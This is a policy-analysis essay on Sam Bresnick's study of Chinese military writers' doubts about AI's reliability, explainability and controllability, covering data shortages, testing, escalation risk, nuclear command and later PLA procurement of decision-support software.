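# Sam Bresnick on Chinese military writers' doubts about AI

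## The question and the sources: Chinese journal articles of 2020–2022

Sam Bresnick studies the military uses of AI and the technological rivalry between the United States and China. He is a research fellow at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which is part of Georgetown University (CSET, *Sam Bresnick*). *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, June 2024) describes the doubts about military AI he found in 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022.

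The articles' authors include officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as well as defence industry engineers and civilian academics. Bresnick calls them all Chinese defence experts. On the whole they expect AI to transform war and want China to have it. They also doubt that present systems are reliable, explainable and controllable enough for combat, and many fear that AI could make a crisis escalate.

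### Two claims in Washington

Bresnick began reading the journal articles because he kept hearing that China is catching up with the United States in military AI, or has already passed it, and that it cares less about the risks. He called both claims "under substantiated" in an interview for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, published as *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024). He had asked people in government and the private sector why they believed these claims, and their answers never quite satisfied him.

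The first claim had prominent backers. Nicolas Chaillan, the Pentagon's first software chief, had just resigned in protest at the slow pace of change when he said in October 2021 that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" (DW, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says*, 2021). In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI tools. According to TIME's account of the hearing, the Defense Department had awarded Scale AI a $249 million deal the year before. Semafor's *Ex-Pentagon chief* repeated an estimate, for which Scale AI was also a source, that the PLA spends 1 to 2 per cent of its budget on AI, compared with the Pentagon's 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

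Bresnick objected to this kind of argument because spending a lot of money does not necessarily mean making a lot of progress. He also told McBrien and colleagues that people in Washington had passed around an uncited figure of $100 billion a year for China's total AI spending, while CSET's own work put it much closer to $10 billion. He did not deny that China was making progress, and he allowed that the Pentagon might need to spend more.

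For the second claim, his study cites *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a US advisory body. The commissioners saw "little evidence" that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing AI weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. They noted that neither Russia nor China had published anything like the Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. They concluded that competitors had shown they were unlikely to follow the same ethical and legal standards.

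That conclusion is better supported for Russia than for China. Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots into combat in Syria. The chapter's examples for China are its pursuit of autonomy across many military systems and its export of armed drones, including one that its maker advertises as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. These examples are good evidence that China wants autonomous weapons, but we can learn very little from them about how the PLA tests what it buys. The commissioners themselves described the Chinese procedures as secret, "if they exist at all".

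The version Bresnick met in conversation was more about motive: China feels that it has to catch up, so it will cut corners on testing. Nobody could point him to official documents or authoritative scholarship that backed this up. (The claim also sits awkwardly beside the stronger form of the first one, in which China has no catching up left to do.)

Bresnick asked what Chinese defence experts were telling each other about which country is ahead. He did not try to settle the question, which he considers "pretty much impossible" to answer at present.

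### Intelligentization and systems warfare

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives the force advanced machinery, vehicles and equipment. Informatization connects the force through networks and data, from command posts to precision weapons. Intelligentization, the third phase, applies AI and related technology across the force. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the Party Congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization and basically complete mechanization by 2020.

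The third phase is attractive because it offers a chance to skip ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, described it as a rare opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a driver might pass a faster car on a bend. The ambition has continued since the articles in Bresnick's study were published. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress, describes the PLA as measuring itself against the United States as its "strong enemy" and continuing to accelerate its work on military AI. Nishanth P writes in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* that the plan China adopted in March 2026 reinforces the shift.

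When Bresnick wrote, the PLA had not released official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and he describes the definitions of such a war as purposefully vague. That is a large part of why he turned to journals.

The PLA expects future wars to be contests between whole systems of forces, and it aims to win by paralysing the critical functions of the enemy's system, as The National Interest's *China Has Big Plans to Win the Next War It Fights* explains. Slides from the US National Defense University, citing a RAND study by Engstrom (2018), *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, divide such a system into five parts: command, firepower, information confrontation, reconnaissance and support. An enemy whose system stops working "loses the will and ability to resist", provided one's own still works.

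On Bresnick's account, AI is meant to find the weak points in the other side's system and to help connect China's own sensors, commanders and weapons quickly enough to strike those points. The second use makes the PLA dependent on every part of the chain from sensor to weapon. An excellent targeting algorithm is of little use if the sensor feeding it is poor or the data cannot reach the commander, so an article on data links or technical standards can belong in a study of military AI.

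### From a database to 59 articles

Others had read this literature before Bresnick. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that the Chinese military believed it was losing the AI competition. Two months later CSET published Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, which reviewed 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by writers much like those Bresnick read. Fedasiuk found experts who expected AI to improve detection, targeting and strikes but also to undermine strategic stability, the state in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first or to race for arms. They most often argued that AI would raise the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Fedasiuk also reported that PLA engineers were short of data, computing power and technically literate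 personnel.

Fedasiuk also found that the Chinese experts tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes because of outdated or inaccurate projections, and compared their alarm to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". This matters for the first Washington claim because a Chinese author who writes that the PLA is behind is partly comparing it with an estimate of American capabilities that may be too high.

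Bresnick began with papers from 2020 and asked the narrower question of which obstacles Chinese experts think their own country faces. He used a 30 March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database of millions of Chinese-language papers to which CSET has access. He searched for papers from the start of 2020 to the end of 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained either "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" together with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". He also searched for "artificial intelligence" together with "weapon".

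The search returned about 250 papers. Bresnick read all the titles and abstracts, discarded the papers unrelated to military AI, and read the remaining 130 in full. Of these, 59 discussed barriers to developing or fielding the technology. He logged each one in detail, recording the author's concerns, the difficulties the author foresaw and any recommendations. The reading took about six months.

PLA personnel or scholars at its academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the remaining 11, eight give no affiliation, two come from companies without clear military links, and one comes from researchers at government ministries. The military and the defence industry together account for 36 papers, about three-fifths of the set. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA school, is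 by far the most common affiliation, and the journal *National Defense Technology* published nine of the papers.

The most debatable step is how Bresnick treated recommendations. Some authors only wrote that the PLA ought to develop something, such as standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, without saying it was bad at anything. Bresnick counted this as evidence of a present weakness, because authors who openly criticize the PLA may harm their careers. For them, "we should build X" is a safe way to write "we lack X", and counting only open admissions would miss a good deal. But engineers everywhere end papers by calling for more research, and many of those calls are routine, so the method probably counts some recommendations that were not meant as admissions of weakness.

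A related difficulty is that some of the 59 papers are about foreign militaries, mostly the American one. For instance, an article by Zeng Zilin on the US Army's adoption of AI is one source for several of the concerns about trust that Bresnick lists. Such doubts may be about the technology in general or its American users, so they aren't necessarily judgments of the PLA. Bresnick sets out to mark which concerns are specific to China.

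### Limits of the evidence

The search terms bias the selection of articles. An author who puts "strategic stability" in an abstract about AI will almost certainly discuss whether AI threatens it, and much the same is true of "deterrence". The corpus is therefore good for learning how Chinese experts think AI could cause escalation, but poor for estimating how many of them worry about it. Complaints about data or testing are less affected, since articles on naval guns and missile seekers probably matched the more neutral word "weapon". The search terms also include no pair with "command", "decision-making" or the PLA's own term, "intelligentization".

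The appendix that lists the search terms also contains a mistake. In the two rows labelled "nuclear weapons", the Chinese column has 威慑, which means "deterrence" and also appears in the two rows above. Either the mistake is only in the table, or the search covered "deterrence" twice and "nuclear weapons" not at all. I think this matters little for coverage alone, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapons" (核武器) contains the word for "weapon" (武器), so a plain text search on "weapon" and "artificial intelligence" should have caught most of the same papers.

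The 59 articles include some on nuclear arms, such as one by Wu Xiaolong and colleagues on how AI affects nuclear weapons. The search could still have missed a paper that mentioned only machine learning.

After the search, Bresnick applied a second filter, choosing 59 papers for close study because they discussed barriers, which the other 71 relevant papers did not. Any claim that most of the experts see some problem therefore describes people who were selected for seeing problems.

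Bresnick does not claim that the articles' writers influence the PLA's decisions. Many do not work for the PLA and may know little about its most sensitive projects. Those who do may not know about them either, and anyone who did would be unlikely to publish the details. Censorship could also distort what is published, since writers may hold back and the state can remove whole publications. Both would tend to hide criticism, so the writers may have deeper doubts than they express in print.

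Other writers had an incentive to exaggerate China's weaknesses. The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor-industry alliance wrote that domestic sensors were well below the best foreign ones, then asked for an industrial policy to fund the companies that make sensor materials. The complaint may be accurate, but it deserves the same skepticism as Alexandr Wang telling Congress that the Pentagon must invest more in AI.

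The set also stops at the end of 2022. The vast majority of the papers predate the October 2022 American controls on semiconductor exports, and all predate the rapid progress in AI since then. An author who wrote in 2021 that AI could not reason about abstract concepts was describing systems that have since been surpassed. Bresnick identified the later years as a subject for future research.

He argues that the articles are worth reading anyway, mostly because of their audience. The authors were writing in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, often in journals that are hard to find on the open internet, and he thinks they were unlikely to deliberately misdescribe the technology to their colleagues. He told McBrien and colleagues that such journals appear to be less censored than the mass media, which the state controls more tightly because they reach so many people. Over three-quarters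 of the 59 papers appeared in publications run by the PLA, the defence industry or other government bodies, so editors inside the system were willing to print them. Bresnick hoped that the Pentagon would treat the study as one data point, a sign that there are "voices within the Chinese system that are concerned about AI risks".

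## June 2024: doubts about reliability, explainability and control

Many of the writers Bresnick read did not trust AI as it stood in 2020–2022. They called it "weak", meaning it suited narrow tasks with clear boundaries. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting wrote that it could not tell combatants from non-combatants. Bresnick listed 20 of these concerns in a table, grouped under six components of trustworthy AI: explainability, controllability, reliability, robustness and security, predictability, and freedom from harmful bias.

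### The six properties

Eight of the 20 entries concern explainability, the degree to which people can understand why a system gave a certain output. A neural network computes its output using a very large number of weights set during training. Engineers may see that it has labeled a radar return as a missile but be unable to say what in the signal led to that label. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, writing about military communication networks, fear that people will not trust recommendations they cannot understand. Han Hongtao, in an article on nuclear combat systems, discusses the risk of using such algorithms in early warning or nuclear command, where an officer may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

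The Chinese word 可解释性 can mean either explainability or interpretability. CSET translates it as explainability. English-speaking researchers often distinguish the two, calling a model "interpretable" only if it is simple enough to follow directly. American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 for an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security decided that each side should write a glossary, so that they could be sure of each other's meaning. The American glossary is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*.

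The Chinese source, from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, covers controllability, the degree to which people can direct, correct or stop a system. It repeats the Chinese government's 2022 position that an "acceptable" autonomous weapon always stays under human control and that people can halt it at any time. An "unacceptable" one must have at least five features, including no human involvement at any point in the mission and no means of stopping it after launch. That definition is very narrow, since any weapon with an off switch falls outside it. Two writers listed under controllability in Bresnick's table raise a deeper doubt. Du Jin, writing on crimes involving AI weapons, and Zhang Guyue, writing on the rules of war for them, warn that people may be unable to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society. Du also wants restrictions on deployment.

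A reliable system does its job consistently under the conditions its designers had in mind. Zhang Dongdong and other authors expect AI's poor reliability to make it harder to use in military settings. Sun Haiyong, whose article is about American military AI, thinks unreliable weapons could make war between great powers more likely.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Zeng Zilin's example is the adversarial sample, an input that an attacker has altered to make a neural network misread it. The attacker works out which changes to an image would most affect the network's answer and makes only those, so a person may notice nothing wrong. Bresnick groups robustness with security, which is harder to translate. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so Bresnick used the context to judge whether an author who said a system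 lacked it was thinking of accidents or of hackers.

A system is predictable if people can foresee what it will do, even if it is unreliable. For example, a missile that always loses its target in fog is predictable. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang blame the unpredictability of autonomous weapons on fuzzy logic, neural networks and deep learning. Fuzzy logic is an odd inclusion, since engineers can usually read its rules. Wu Xiaolong and colleagues, writing about nuclear weapons, expect a lack of predictability to cause more accidents and mistakes.

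A biased AI system errs consistently in one direction, for example by regularly mistaking one type of ship for another. The only entry on bias cites Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, who see it as a problem for image recognition in particular. They fear misjudgements and false alarms serious enough to threaten strategic stability.

### Data, standards and testing

Any army's neural networks could have these faults. The authors often start with data when they explain why the PLA in particular will struggle to correct them.

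Li Bo-xia and colleagues point out that China has not fought a war in over four decades, so it has little combat data to train intelligent weapons on. The PLA relies instead on exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Simulation could fill some of the gap, but it takes time and money.

The PLA also uses its data poorly. In an article on naval gunnery, Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy explain that some military data exists on paper and is seldom digitized. This introduces errors and keeps other parts of the force from getting records they might use to train systems. Wang and Hu add that the PLA keeps poor track of what data it owns. Bresnick gave McBrien and colleagues the example of one unit with very good drone images and another with none. If the first unit doesn't share its images, the second unit's systems suffer for no technical reason.

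Collecting more data would help, but it would also give an enemy more to attack. Chen and colleagues warn that adversaries could contaminate training data, and Du Jin and Wu Xiaolong's team both note that larger data stores are harder to protect.

Standards are a separate problem. Xu Chenhua says the standardization of intelligent weapons is still at an early stage. Guo Yong-jin and Ju Hong-bin complain that unmanned equipment for use at sea is being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without common formats and interfaces, one company's drone may not be able to pass a target to another company's missile, and the PLA's plans for systems warfare depend on such connections.

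Missing standards also weaken testing and evaluation, which militaries use to establish that a system works as intended before relying on it. Niu and Wang argue that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, because future wars are too complex and uncertain, and that the tests may be dangerous. Other authors complain about the cost of testing. Xue Ying and Fang Chao raise the more basic problem that evaluators struggle to measure how intelligent a system is, and people are reluctant to trust a quality they cannot verify.

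Testing each part separately is not enough either. A drone that passes every trial alone may still fail in a swarm, where it depends on the network and on the other drones' sensors. Wang and Hu therefore want everyone involved, from device makers to end users, to test their own products rigorously before anyone links them together.

### One model, from exercise to battle

Suppose a navy wants an air-launched missile that can pick out warships by itself. Engineers train its recognition model on images from exercises, half showing warships and half other vessels. They test it on images they held back from training, and it labels 95 per cent of each kind correctly.

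If the missile is then used in wartime over a busy strait with 2,000 vessels, 100 of them warships, the model correctly identifies 95 of the warships. It also wrongly identifies 5 per cent of the other 1,900 vessels as warships, which is another 95. Half of the vessels it marks as targets are therefore not warships, even though the model performs as well as it did in the test.

In practice it would probably perform worse. Chen Weijun and colleagues, in an article on air-to-surface weapons, note that military and civilian ships are hard to tell apart in crowded waters and that false targets and camouflage can deceive sensors. If the exercises contained few decoys, the model has had little chance to learn to recognize them, but it will still label every vessel. An officer who sees the label "warship" cannot find out what in the image produced it. Unless the officer checks the label by other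 means, the missile may hit a ferry, but if every vessel has to be checked this way, the system saves very little time.

The battle would produce new images, but they may not be much use for training. Li and colleagues point out that the fog of war and enemy deception make it difficult to label combat data credibly. Engineers would need to know whether a burning shape on the horizon was a frigate or a decoy before they could train on the image. Better testing before the battle would have helped. Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou, who work on missile seekers, want standard datasets for testing, which would at least let the navy compare one supplier's 95 per cent with another's. These datasets would reveal the problem in the strait only if they included enough fishing boats.

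### "Double-edged sword"

According to Bresnick, the Chinese military writers repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword", although his endnote for the phrase cites only Wang and Hu's article. They still want the PLA to use AI. Bresnick found at least one writer, Ma Zhixuan, who explicitly advises caution in applying military AI, but he reports none who wants the PLA to do without it. Much of their writing about data is practical advice on how to work with less of it. They recommend algorithms that learn from small samples, and transfer learning, which adapts what a model learned on one problem to a similar one. Other suggestions include simulated data, combining data with human knowledge in a form machines can use, and partnerships with commercial data companies.

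Most of the writers also believe that the United States is ahead of China in the military use of AI. Xue and Fang, who worked at a Tsinghua University laboratory, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers. Bresnick suspects that Xue and Fang overstated how far behind China is. He told McBrien and colleagues that some writers think the gap is growing, while the worry in Washington is that the United States is falling behind.

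*基于比较分析的人工智能技术创新路径研究* (房, 李 and colleagues, 2020), a paper on paths for AI innovation, shows the same combination of doubt and ambition. Two of its authors have the same names as Xue and Fang. The paper says AI needs better explainability, robustness and security, then recommends converting civilian AI research directly to military use as the first of three steps.

Some of the writers Bresnick cites were fairly relaxed about the consequences of AI. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (贾 and 王, 2020), a paper by two civilian academics on how AI changes the form of war, is one of his sources on the limits of current AI and the fog of war. Yet it concludes that AI will strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without upsetting the stability that rests on nuclear weapons.

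CSET's *Key Takeaways for "China's Military AI Roadblocks"*, a one-page summary, presents the finding on trust most positively, saying that many of the experts "advocate for the development and use of trustworthy AI in military systems". The full study puts more stress on their misgivings about systems that fall short. The two statements are compatible, but they leave open what the experts would do if a useful system were ready before it was trustworthy, which is the case Washington worries about. Engineers may know all the risks of a weapon and still want to field it early, particularly if they think the other side is ahead. The articles are therefore good evidence that Chinese experts are aware of the risks and care about them, but much weaker evidence that the PLA would accept a delay.

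### What the endnotes support

Bresnick gives sources for all 20 entries in the table, which draw on 18 articles. Zeng's article on the US Army supports five entries, and Niu and Wang's article on arms control for lethal autonomous weapons supports four. Four of the five entries that cite Zeng also have other sources, so without that article the table would lose only the entry on adversarial samples. Explainability has eight entries and control has two, but Bresnick presents the entries as examples, so these counts do not measure how much each problem worries the writers.

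Bresnick suggests that controllability may be the most important concern, but the table has only two entries for it. One cites only Du's article, and the other cites both Du and Zhang Guyue. Both are writing about law and regulation, and neither gives a first-hand account of trying to stop a misbehaving system. Elsewhere, Bresnick cites an article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who have PLA affiliations, for the concern that losing control of AI could cause escalation. So the worry exists inside the military, but the study gives little information about the reasons for it.

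It is also unclear how many of these doubts are about the PLA's own AI. Going by their titles, three of the 18 articles are about American or Russian systems, six are about law, regulation or arms control, and four are about nuclear weapons or strategic stability. The other five are about military AI in general or particular equipment, such as missile seekers and communication networks.

An article about a foreign army may still contain a message for the PLA. Zeng's title refers to "implications" as well as American measures and challenges, and the implications are presumably for China. Sun's claim about unreliable weapons and great-power war is harder to read this way, since it may be a complaint about American AI alone. 江 (2025) has a similar emphasis in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a later article on American military AI and strategic stability, arguing that the United States is using AI to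 preserve its absolute military superiority and that this may damage stability with China.

The complaints about data and standards are much better evidence about the PLA. Qian and Sheng work at a Chinese naval academy and describe Chinese records, so American problems could not explain what they wrote. Bresnick makes roughly the same distinction. He lists trustworthy AI among the difficulties that the US military seems to share, and data, sensors, standards and testing among those that may be especially relevant to China. Some problems in the second group are still universal, since no military can test a weapon in every scenario.

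### The doubts in 2024 and 2025

In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed a more recent set of Chinese writings for the American research organization RAND. They read more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA, as well as public statements by senior officers. Most of this literature is about using AI to speed up the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

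PLA researchers' worries about data have barely changed. They still lack real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and still propose common measurement standards, synthetic data and algorithms that need fewer examples. They also remain concerned about enemy interference. Wang and colleagues found warnings about hidden backdoors in AI systems, fake signals and maps that could mislead those systems, and attacks on the computing centres and power plants that keep them running.

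Other concerns reflect newer technology. PLA writers now worry about hallucinations, in which a model presents false output as true, and about "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever the AI does not show them. Some expect AI to make mistakes so unlike human ones that its users will fail to imagine them.

Writers now also pay more attention to the people using the systems. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users have to ask the right questions, understand its limits and settle in advance who is accountable. Several authors want standard AI courses for military personnel. Explainability is not one of RAND's main themes, but its sources include a 2025 paper on an interpretable method for predicting how a wargame will develop, so at least some engineers are working on it.

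The two studies differ most on control. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications paid little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency" or escalation. They suggest that the writers may be uninterested in these risks, fail to appreciate them, discuss them only in classified or internal journals, or leave them to civilian researchers.

The choice of journals could also explain much of the difference. RAND's list is mostly technical, with titles on automation, missiles and electronic warfare. It includes no journals of law or international relations and omits *National Defense Technology*, the most common journal in Bresnick's set. Du's and Zhang Guyue's articles on control would not have appeared in RAND's sample even if they had come out in 2024. Bresnick's search terms were also more likely to find authors who worry about escalation. RAND's team could read only the abstracts or summaries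 of some articles, and engineers tend to put their reservations in the body of a paper.

The worry about control is easy to find outside RAND's 16 journals. Two civilian writers, 王 and 石 (2025), warn in *进攻性人工智能的道德考量与全球治理*, a paper on the ethics of offensive AI, that machine judgement is uncontrollable in complex situations and that the "black box" blurs responsibility. 廖, 王 and 李 (2024), who write from a PLA unit, the Xinjiang Military District and the Army Engineering University, review military uses of AI in *人工智能在军事领域的应用综述*. Like the earlier authors, they still call current AI "weak". They want strict control over any military use of strong AI, to prevent outcomes that are bad for humanity, but say in the same abstract that China must actively develop military AI now.

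## September 2024 to March 2026: escalation in the journals, decision software in the procurement files

Three months after his study, Bresnick returned to the same literature in a Lawfare article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024). Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to the use of nuclear weapons. Almost every paper he had read that mentioned it argued that AI would make escalation harder to control. He does not say how many papers did so, and his search terms favoured authors who had this worry.

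### How a crisis could escalate

The vast majority of the writers worried about speed and about leaving decisions to machines. AI shortens the time between detecting something and acting on it. When both sides have it, each has less time to work out whether a collision or a launch was deliberate, or to ask the other side. Asking is already difficult. China cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not answer the US defense secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

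Delegating decisions to machines removes the person who might have slowed an escalation. Suppose one side programs its patrol drones to jam any aircraft that locks a radar on them, and the other programs its drones to fire when jammed. Each rule looks defensive by itself, but when the drones meet, they may go from a radar lock to shooting in seconds without any malfunction. Authors with PLA affiliations warned that delegating decisions to lethal autonomous weapons "may lead to escalation of conflicts" and threaten strategic stability. Others wrote that such systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

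A crisis could also begin with a fault. An AI system that nobody can fully explain may show "unexpected behavior" that causes an accident. The other side sees only a drone or a missile doing something hostile, and cannot tell an accident from an order. Some authors expect the race for military AI to push countries into fielding systems before they have tested them properly, with malfunctions leading to "uncontrolled conflict escalation". (This is much the same fear that people in Washington expressed to Bresnick about China.)

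Bresnick reports only a general worry that AI-enabled cyberattack and defence could spread a conflict beyond cyberspace. In a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter explains how this could happen, citing analysts at the National University of Defense Technology. AI-enabled cyberattacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that the victim would have little time to detect the attack or identify the attacker. A government that fears losing its weapons is under pressure to use them, especially if it plans to launch as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles.

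Some of the writers Bresnick quotes also fear that unexplained AI errors would make nuclear command systems less reliable and raise the risk of "accidental nuclear conflict".

Writers at the National University of Defense Technology concluded that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force also expected AI to "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Better engineering could prevent malfunctions, but it would do nothing about speed, and commanders may be more willing to hand decisions to a system that rarely fails.

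### War situation control

The PLA uses the term "war situation control" for steering a crisis or war so that it serves political aims. The subject is prominent in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, an official text that guides PLA thinking. Chinese theorists hold that crises create opportunities, and PLA guidance from 2013 treats measured escalation as a possible way to achieve political goals. Bresnick thinks China manoeuvres riskily near American forces and neglects crisis hotlines because it is confident that it can control a crisis and benefit from it.

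Bresnick's main inference is that the journal writers are, in effect, disagreeing with this theory, most of which predates military AI. If AI makes crises uncontrollable, Beijing can no longer count on raising the pressure and stopping where it likes.

The inference is reasonable, but Bresnick draws it himself by comparing two bodies of writing, and he quotes no author who names the theory and rejects it. The disagreement is also mainly about conventional crises, where strategists have seemed optimistic that planning and technology would let China steer events. Chinese theorists were already less confident about controlling nuclear escalation, so an author who fears an accidental nuclear war may be adding a new reason for an old doubt.

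A defender of the theory could still reply that if technology is one of the means of control, the side with better AI may expect to control a crisis better than its opponent. The journal writers would answer that control depends on both sides' machines, and that having the faster one does not make the other predictable. Their argument seems stronger, but nothing suggests that it has prevailed within the PLA. Bresnick says that their articles are not authoritative guidance, and he saw no indication that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises. Chinese leaders may therefore enter the next crisis still confident that they can control it, despite the specialists' doubts.

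### AI in nuclear command

Later accounts of the Chinese debate on nuclear weapons show more disagreement than Bresnick's article does. Richter found experts who see a strong case for using AI in early warning. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes China is building the sensors it would need to retaliate before an incoming warhead explodes. Commanders would then have a lot of data to assess and very little time. AI could screen the data, separate false warnings from real ones and suggest responses, which would give leaders more time to decide. The writers who worry about speed expect AI to leave leaders less time.

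Other experts doubt that the screening would work because there is little good training data on nuclear attacks, and an adversary could selectively hide or reveal information to make a model draw the wrong conclusion. Someone could also make a deepfake of a country's leaders and leak it to another country's intelligence service.

The experts also disagree about whether AI threatens China's ability to retaliate. An article in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and destroy nuclear forces, giving the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction". Sceptics answered that drones with conventional payloads can do little damage to a reinforced silo, and lack the range to hunt launchers hidden in mountains or submarines in the open ocean.

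Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command and insist on human intervention. They fear unexplainable errors, miscalculation under time pressure, escalation caused by compromised data, and autonomous weapons. Yuan adds that because AI is a "black box", neither side can judge the basis of the other's AI decisions. Yet Yuan finds general confidence that strategic stability will survive, since present uses of AI are limited and nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by hardening, hiding and duplicating their forces.

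This is calmer than Bresnick's summary, in which the experts expect nuclear clashes to become more probable. The two are compatible, since a risk can grow without becoming large enough to upset the nuclear balance. But they are not independent, because Yuan and Richter share sources with Bresnick. Yuan cites Wu Xiaolong's team and Han Hongtao, and Richter cites Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, all of whom Bresnick also uses. Much of Richter's other evidence dates from 2018 to 2021. Some newer writing continues the warnings. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, of the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways AI in nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation.

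### Obstacles inside the PLA

At the end of 2024, Bresnick argued in *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, that China was investing heavily in AI for decision-making, precision and resource allocation but still faced significant challenges. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he questioned whether the PLA had enough technically skilled people. He also suggested that its centralized decision-making might stop it from making good use of AI decision support systems, which gather and analyse data and recommend actions to commanders.

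The China analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that the PLA's dual structure, which gives political commissars equal standing with commanders, may hinder rapid decisions with AI. Software that produces a recommendation in ten seconds saves little time if the officer who receives it needs a commissar's agreement and a superior's permission before acting.

### More than 9,000 requests

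*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA is trying to buy, which can't be learned from journal articles and doctrine. It is based on requests for proposal (RFPs), public notices in which the PLA describes a product it wants and invites bids. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024 in a larger set of procurement documents, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese, and concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

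The requests often have low budgets, and the PLA frequently wants the work finished within three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. They think this also explains why the PLA publishes such sensitive requests, since the military wants bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. But many of the notices require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out new firms.

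The PLA's requests for decision support range from the tactical to the global. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. At the strategic level, the PLA wanted tools to follow world events through news, social media and business data, and predict political tension or social unrest. One request was for "trend prediction for certain types of events", including their time, location and future direction. Another was for help planning commanders' responses to major events at home and abroad.

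### Officers and machines

Many armies want such software, but China may have a further reason. In *China's AI Arsenal* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that a fast-moving conflict would overwhelm it. Few PLA officers have made decisions under fire, and software that anticipates an enemy's movements might make up for some of that inexperience. The danger is that leaders will treat the software as a substitute for good officers, even though weak officers are the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

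Distrust of officers can be about their loyalty as well as their skill. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, raises the possibility that continued corruption at high rank could lead the PLA to seek AI-enabled command to bypass disloyal officers.

The evidence that the PLA wants these systems to compensate for weak officers comes mostly from outside the procurement files, since RFPs describe products and seldom mention the shortcomings of the buyer's officers. Probasco and colleagues write in their summary that the PLA "views" the systems as such compensation. Their conclusions put it better, saying more cautiously that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in the systems for that reason.

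Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, also challenges the idea. Lim searched *PLA Daily* from January 2018 to June 2026 and found almost no support for replacing commanders with AI. The newspaper held this position throughout. The number of articles that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but most of that rise reflects growing coverage, since articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period.

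Lim sees a divergence between what the PLA buys and what it tells its own personnel. But a decision support system formally leaves the decision with the commander, so the PLA can buy thousands of them without contradicting its newspaper. The system would replace the commander in practice if he lacked confidence and approved whatever appeared on the screen, and neither a keyword count nor a request for proposals could show that happening.

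The shortage of experienced commanders has worsened. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, who, according to Lim, were the last two top military leaders with substantial operational experience.

### Misread and false signals

Systems that learn from open sources can mistake precautions for signs of an attack. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington evacuates its diplomats' families as a precaution, and news sites report it. A system that has learned that evacuations often precede attacks raises its estimate of the chance of an American strike, and an inexperienced commander puts forces on alert. American satellites detect the alert, and Washington, which was trying to avoid a war, now has a reason to prepare for one.

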